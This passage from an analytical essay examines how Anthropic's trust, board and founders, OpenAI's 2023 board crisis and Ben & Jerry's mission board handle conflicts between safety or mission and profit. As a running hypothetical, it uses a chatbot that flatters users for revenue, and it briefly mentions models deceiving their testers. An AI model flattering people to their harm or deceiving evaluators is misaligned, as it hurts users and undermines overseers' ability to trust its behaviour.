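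An override by founders and employees is probably less dangerous to safety corrections than one by investors. A fund that bought Anthropic stock to make money has little reason to keep a trust that costs it money. Amodei says many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and they know more about its models than any fund manager does. But employees often own stock too, and they work for the founders. If a new model was about to double the value of their shares, and the trustees were threatening to replace directors over it, some employees would easily decide that the trustees had misunderstood the risks.

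The override also leaves the trust weakest against the people it most needs to restrain. If outside investors demand a reckless release, the founders and trustees can resist together. If the founders want the release themselves, only the employees stand between them and control of the trust. (Some people think the larger danger is trustees who answer to nobody. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, for one, argues for an investor override.)

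### Who can enforce the trust agreement

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains who could sue the trustees under the trust agreement if they stopped doing their job, for example by filling the board with friends of the chief executive and never asking about safety. Voting trustees, Anthropic itself and the holder of the Class F share can sue. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 percent of the votes in a defined group of shares continuously for a year, and they must keep at least that much until the case ends.

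The group, called "Non-Trust Voting Shares", excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' Class F share. Anthropic (2026) set the listing price at $83 a share, which valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Ten percent of the company would cost $150 billion at that price, but 10 percent of the group would cost less because Class N shares don't vote.

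Amazon and Google's 28 percent is Class N stock, as is about 5 percent that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit projects. Excluding those shares, the voting stock was worth about $1 trillion, so 10 percent of it would have cost about $100 billion, slightly more than investors paid for all the stock in Anthropic's public offering. That cost would rise toward $150 billion if Amazon and Google sold their shares, because Class N generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it.

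By comparison, a shareholder needs only $2 million of Anthropic stock to sue the directors over the balancing duty, about one fifty-thousandth as much. Someone who bought stock in the offering would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue over the trust agreement. The founders' Class A shares, about 240 million each, would easily meet the 10 percent threshold, but they can already sue through their Class F share.

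In practice, therefore, the likely plaintiffs are insiders. Anthropic's managers and founders would have no reason to complain about trustees who leave management alone. A dissenting trustee might complain, but the other trustees could decline to reappoint him when his one-year term ended. Users and the public have the best reason to object to passive trustees, but they have no right to sue under the agreement.

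Delaware's attorney general probably has no general duty to supervise Anthropic's trust as she supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, because the trust isn't charitable. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of particular people.

Even a plaintiff who could sue might struggle to prove a breach. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains that the trustees, like the directors, must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. Trustees who backed a board that kept a profitable but harmful feature could argue that they had combined the two. OpenAI's rule that its directors consider only the mission on safety issues would at least rule out that defense.

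### Who decides on a model release

The trustees do not approve each new version of Claude, Anthropic's main AI model. Popular AI points out that the filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, as saying he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on a release.

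Anthropic manages dangerous capabilities under its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Sharma describes it, the company first prepares a Risk Report. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the model. A specialist group, the Frontier Red Team, also examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work.

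The chief executive needs permission from outside management in one situation, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other companies. The argument is then that the model is risky, but releasing it adds relatively little danger because similar models already exist. In that situation, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose a new version of Claude could help criminals hack into hospitals, and Anthropic's safeguards catch only some attempts. If the chief executive wants to release it because a rival's model is just as capable, the board and the trustees can each veto the release. But he and the Responsible Scaling Officer can release it without the trustees' approval if he concludes that the safeguards are good enough on their own.

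The argument covered by the rule is dangerous because every company in a race can use it at once. But the rule also gives the chief executive a reason not to make the argument openly. The people who want the release write the report, and they might avoid the need for approval by relying mostly on the safeguards and mentioning rivals only briefly. Sharma asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that managers get the required approvals before acting.

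OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, since it can halt a release even when the company thinks the model is safe enough. The trustees would usually have to act through the board. They could ask the directors to order a delay and replace any who refused, and a new majority could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That would be a drastic way to stop a release only days away. The trustees' power over the board could work better in a longer dispute, because a chief executive who knows they can change the board has a reason to listen to them before they do.

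The trust does have one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which is its greater independence. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the OpenAI board they are supposed to oversee, and most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, and the company describes them as financially disinterested.

### What Anthropic told investors

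Anthropic told investors in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. It described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also disclosed the directors' balancing duty and warned that safety assessments might lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

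These statements are candid, and they also help protect Anthropic legally. An investor who loses money because Anthropic holds back a model will find it hard to argue that the company hid the possibility.

Mowshowitz thought the filing could have been bolder. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He may be right, but the filing was a sales document as well as a legal one, and Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to keep out promises that investors or critics could later quote in court. The filing therefore allows Anthropic to make expensive safety corrections but contains very few specific commitments to make them.

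As a "controlled company", Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's usual rules about independent directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the board's nominating and governance committee. That committee receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. The notice gives her an early chance to comment on who will oversee the founders, though it doesn't give the committee a veto.

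### The flattering chatbot at Anthropic

If Anthropic were the company with the flattering chatbot, the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not apply, because it addresses dangers on a much larger scale than flattery that harms people one at a time. Managers would decide the question themselves or take it to the board.

If the directors approved the correction, they would be safer from lawsuits and removal than almost any other board in America. The PBC statute would protect them in court, the trust would keep shareholders from voting out four of them, and the founders' votes would protect the other three. At other companies, shareholders' power to replace the board pushes directors toward profit, but Anthropic has largely removed that power.

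The same protection covers directors who keep the flattery. Outside shareholders who cared about the harmed users could not vote the directors out. They could sue over the balancing duty, but they would probably lose because of the safe harbor. Directors without a conflict of interest who balanced badly would also be very unlikely to pay damages, unless Anthropic's charter departs from the default in Section 365(c). The users would depend on the trustees caring enough about the problem to raise it with the directors or replace some of them.

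The directors would not badly need the $300 million a year from flattery. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and at that rate the company takes in $300 million in less than two days. A correction that cost 20 percent of revenue would be a much harder test.

Some commercial pressures also remain. Each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a decision that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which makes personal greed less of a concern, but they can still want the price to rise so that they have more to give.

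Anthropic's suppliers have influence too, although their shares carry no votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A safety correction that caused Anthropic to miss a target could therefore cost it financing as well as sales. Zinner puts the company's long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 30. He notes that nothing shows a supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic.

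The listing has made that pressure easier to resist for now. According to Zinner, Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its November stock sales, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before those sales. Sharma suggests that boards test their safety commitments by working out whether the company could survive a 90-day delay, which Anthropic almost certainly could.

### The November 2026 delay

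The first public test came on November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from very large amounts of data.) The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

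Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision to pause pretraining, and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed to another sacrifice described in Amodei's essay, which was that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

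Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, but it would be only what the next model would have added, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing ones. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.75 billion in six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a six-week wait would cost about $775 million, and more if customers left for a rival. The pause on general releases could cost more because it has no fixed end date.

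The law gave Anthropic's directors plenty of room to make this decision. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could argue that the directors gave too little weight to investors' financial interests, but the safe harbor would almost certainly protect them if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. An ordinary corporation could have made the same decision to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets, from theft. The delay is therefore weak evidence that PBC status changes decisions.

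Investors have a slightly stronger argument about timing, because the delay began in November, the same month Anthropic sold them stock. If the company decided on the delay before the sale and did not tell buyers, they could argue that it left out an important fact. They would have to show that a six-week delay mattered to the value of a company expected to operate for decades, which would not be easy.

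Critics mostly complained that the delay was too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. Forecasters at his organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

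Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) partly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than it seemed. In October he had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The November delay of six weeks counts against that prediction, though he would like a much longer one.

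The delay provides less evidence about the trust. Amodei wrote that "we" decided on it, which leaves open whether the board or the trustees took part. He also wanted the delay himself, so nobody had to overrule him.

Supporters of the trust think it will matter when that is no longer true. Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic on the design, present it as a way to have experts choose most of the board. Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

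Mowshowitz expects the trust to be a good-governance body and not a safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this view. They come from global health, national security, economics and physics, so they can recognize a dishonest executive or a reckless process, but they may find it harder to challenge Anthropic's own scientists about whether a model is deceiving its testers. The board's safety and risk committee has a similar weakness. Reuters reported in October that its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

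Committee members and trustees don't need to be AI researchers if they have good advisers and are willing to use them. Bernanke and Narasimhan both have long experience of making decisions based on technical advice. Committee members and trustees must also act against the founders when the advice is alarming and a great deal of money depends on ignoring it, which is harder. If directors appointed by the trustees ordered a six-month delay that Amodei opposed, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and the employees would have to choose between the trustees' judgment and that of the people who hired them.

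## Mission boards against owners: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's

Anthropic's trustees have not yet publicly opposed the founders, so nobody knows who would win such a dispute. At two other companies, directors responsible for protecting the mission have used their legal power against investors or owners. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, fought its owner for more than four years, and none of them is still on the board.

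### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also controlled its business, then a limited liability company. Microsoft owned 49 percent of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors seem to have owed a duty only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

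The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call without Brockman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

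Over the weekend Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably a correct description of the directors' legal duties. The directors of a PBC would at least have had to weigh the investors' losses.

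On Sunday the board told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

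On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What employees and Microsoft could threaten

Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on who ran OpenAI. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, the directors would have controlled a company with about 70 employees and little influence over how anyone developed AI. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to leave believable, because the staff could go together and continue much the same work.

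Money may have mattered to the employees too. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls workers paid in stock "superstakeholders" and warns that AI startups are unusually dependent on scarce talent. Suppose the directors of the company with the flattering chatbot dismissed a chief executive who refused to give up the $300 million a year. If the correction reduced the company's value by $3 billion, and its 1,000 employees owned 10 percent of the stock, they would lose an average of $300,000 each on paper. Many of them might well sign a letter demanding the chief executive's return.

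OpenAI's employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had explained so little about its decision. Whatever their reasons, they overruled the board without any formal right to do so.

It is unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Press accounts that Fried and Reiter cite suggest a mixture of reasons. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

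These explanations overlap, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company's models are safe. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the board was trying to delay, restrict or withdraw a particular model. The crisis shows how hard it was for the board to dismiss a popular chief executive, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the board had ordered a safety correction and left him in his job.

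### The board of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 the company's stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to share control with an independent board.

Nine of the board's eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only independent directors could remove an independent director. Unilever filled the other two seats and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations.

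Ben & Jerry's independent directors had "primary responsibility" for preserving the company's historical social mission and protecting its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. They also directed the company's charitable giving. But unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, they could not dismiss the chief executive or tell the staff what to do.

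For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board later said that in 2008 it had objected to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had agreed to keep the plant open. If that account is right, a mission board persuaded an owner to abandon a business decision for the sake of a community, and the dispute drew almost no attention outside the company.

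The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. It said it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Israeli law did not let him refuse to sell in the territories while selling in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told NBC that this was not its position.

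Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and Unilever settled with him in June 2022. It gave him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, even though the directors had tried to end those sales.

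### Two lawsuits and a new owner

The board sued Unilever in July 2022 for transferring the Israeli business without its consent. The two sides settled that December, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or direct help for the farmers who grow them.

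The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found that the company had acted reasonably. The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, failed to make the almond payments, and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

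In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors called the changes "corporate overreach" and asked the court for permission to challenge them.

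Magnum also alleged in January that Mittal had committed serious misconduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026). In September it accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the second lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The former directors' claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

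Unilever also cut off its funding of about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Cohen says Magnum is destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Trump. Magnum replies that Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

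### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians worry that they will give in to investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. Outsiders cannot replace these guardians, and their pay does not reward them for serving the mission well. They may therefore hurt both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

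They compare the governing documents, court filings and press coverage of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, the only three companies they know of where guardians can override investors and the mission clearly conflicts with profit. They leave out companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims that fit well with the investors' interests.

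In their account, both boards that used their full power failed. Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever billions of dollars and ended up with permanent sales in Israel. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, and most of them left while Altman stayed. Researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies.

Fried and Reiter therefore favor an override like the one Anthropic announced in 2023, which let a large enough majority of shareholders remove the trustees. Fried told Gioino that under such a rule guardians can "push things in a certain direction, but they can't go too far".

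The argument that guardians can misjudge their own power is convincing. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled the trademark but not the business, and OpenAI's directors could not make the staff stay even though they controlled the business. Both boards made a very public decision without the support they needed to carry it out.

The evidence about the size of the damage is weaker. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the Israel announcement. But Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time, and the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger loss, $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, but other causes could have contributed more over a longer period. Fried and Reiter also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, which Reuters linked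 to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

The claim that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their mission is also hard to support. If the independent review was right, they were not acting mainly on safety concerns. Murati signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so her later departure is poor evidence that the board's defeat drove out people who cared about safety. The nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity, and safety-minded researchers might do that just as well at another company.

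Two failures are a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. They chose companies where the mission conflicts sharply with profit, so it is not surprising that they found sharp conflicts. They also had no comparable group of companies without guardians, though ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives badly and take political positions that anger customers. Guardians who succeed quietly, as Ben & Jerry's board says it did in Waterbury, are easy to miss. (Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

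Another difficulty with the case for an override is that investors got most of what they wanted at both companies without one. Unilever sold the Israeli business over the board's objections, and Microsoft helped bring Altman back. Fried and Reiter could reasonably answer that guardians who knew investors could remove them would have backed down earlier, saving everyone a great deal of money. That is a good reason for investors to want an override, but a weaker reason to think it would make the public safer. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that the danger is a parent company that nobody can restrain.

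Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is really at risk. The flattering chatbot does not threaten humanity, so investors could easily decide that guardians who insisted on fixing it were being unreasonable. An investor override would most endanger safety corrections like this, where the harm is serious but limited and the cost is obvious. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know which arrangement is best for society.

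The override that Anthropic disclosed in October belongs to its founders and employees, so it would not give outside investors the protection that Fried and Reiter had in mind.

### Companies that follow the money

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, has the opposite worry. Her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, compares the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with what they do. She finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

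Her explanation is that AI costs so much that every developer has to please the people who pay for it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Fried and Reiter add that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its profit caps, which supports her explanation.

The 2023 crisis also fits her view. OpenAI's directors had about as much legal freedom to ignore investors as any board could have, and they still lost within five days. They were willing to let the company fail, so neither timidity nor too much concern for money explains why they lost.

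A comparison of three companies cannot show that legal structure makes no difference. Alphabet can fund AI from its advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside investors. If Anthropic's trust made it more cautious and its need for money made it less cautious, it might behave much like Alphabet even though the trust had an effect. To separate these effects, Lévesque would need similar companies with different structures, and there are too few leading AI developers for that.

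Outsiders also see only some of the relevant decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". A company that retrains a profitable but harmful model may never announce it, while everyone can see a reckless release. This could make the companies look more driven by profit than they are. Secrecy can also make them look less driven by profit, for example by hiding a safety warning that managers ignored.

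The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic count against the strongest form of Lévesque's claim. She could answer that a short delay protects a company's reputation and therefore its profits, so money and mission did not conflict. But almost any sacrifice can be described as good business in the long run, and if she explained every delay this way, no evidence could count against her claim.

The evidence better supports a more modest version of her claim. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, writes that corporate structure "alone does not force" companies to live up to their missions. The delays are consistent with this, since there is no public sign that guardians imposed the recent ones on unwilling managers. Refuting it would take a case in which guardians imposed an expensive correction that the chief executive opposed.
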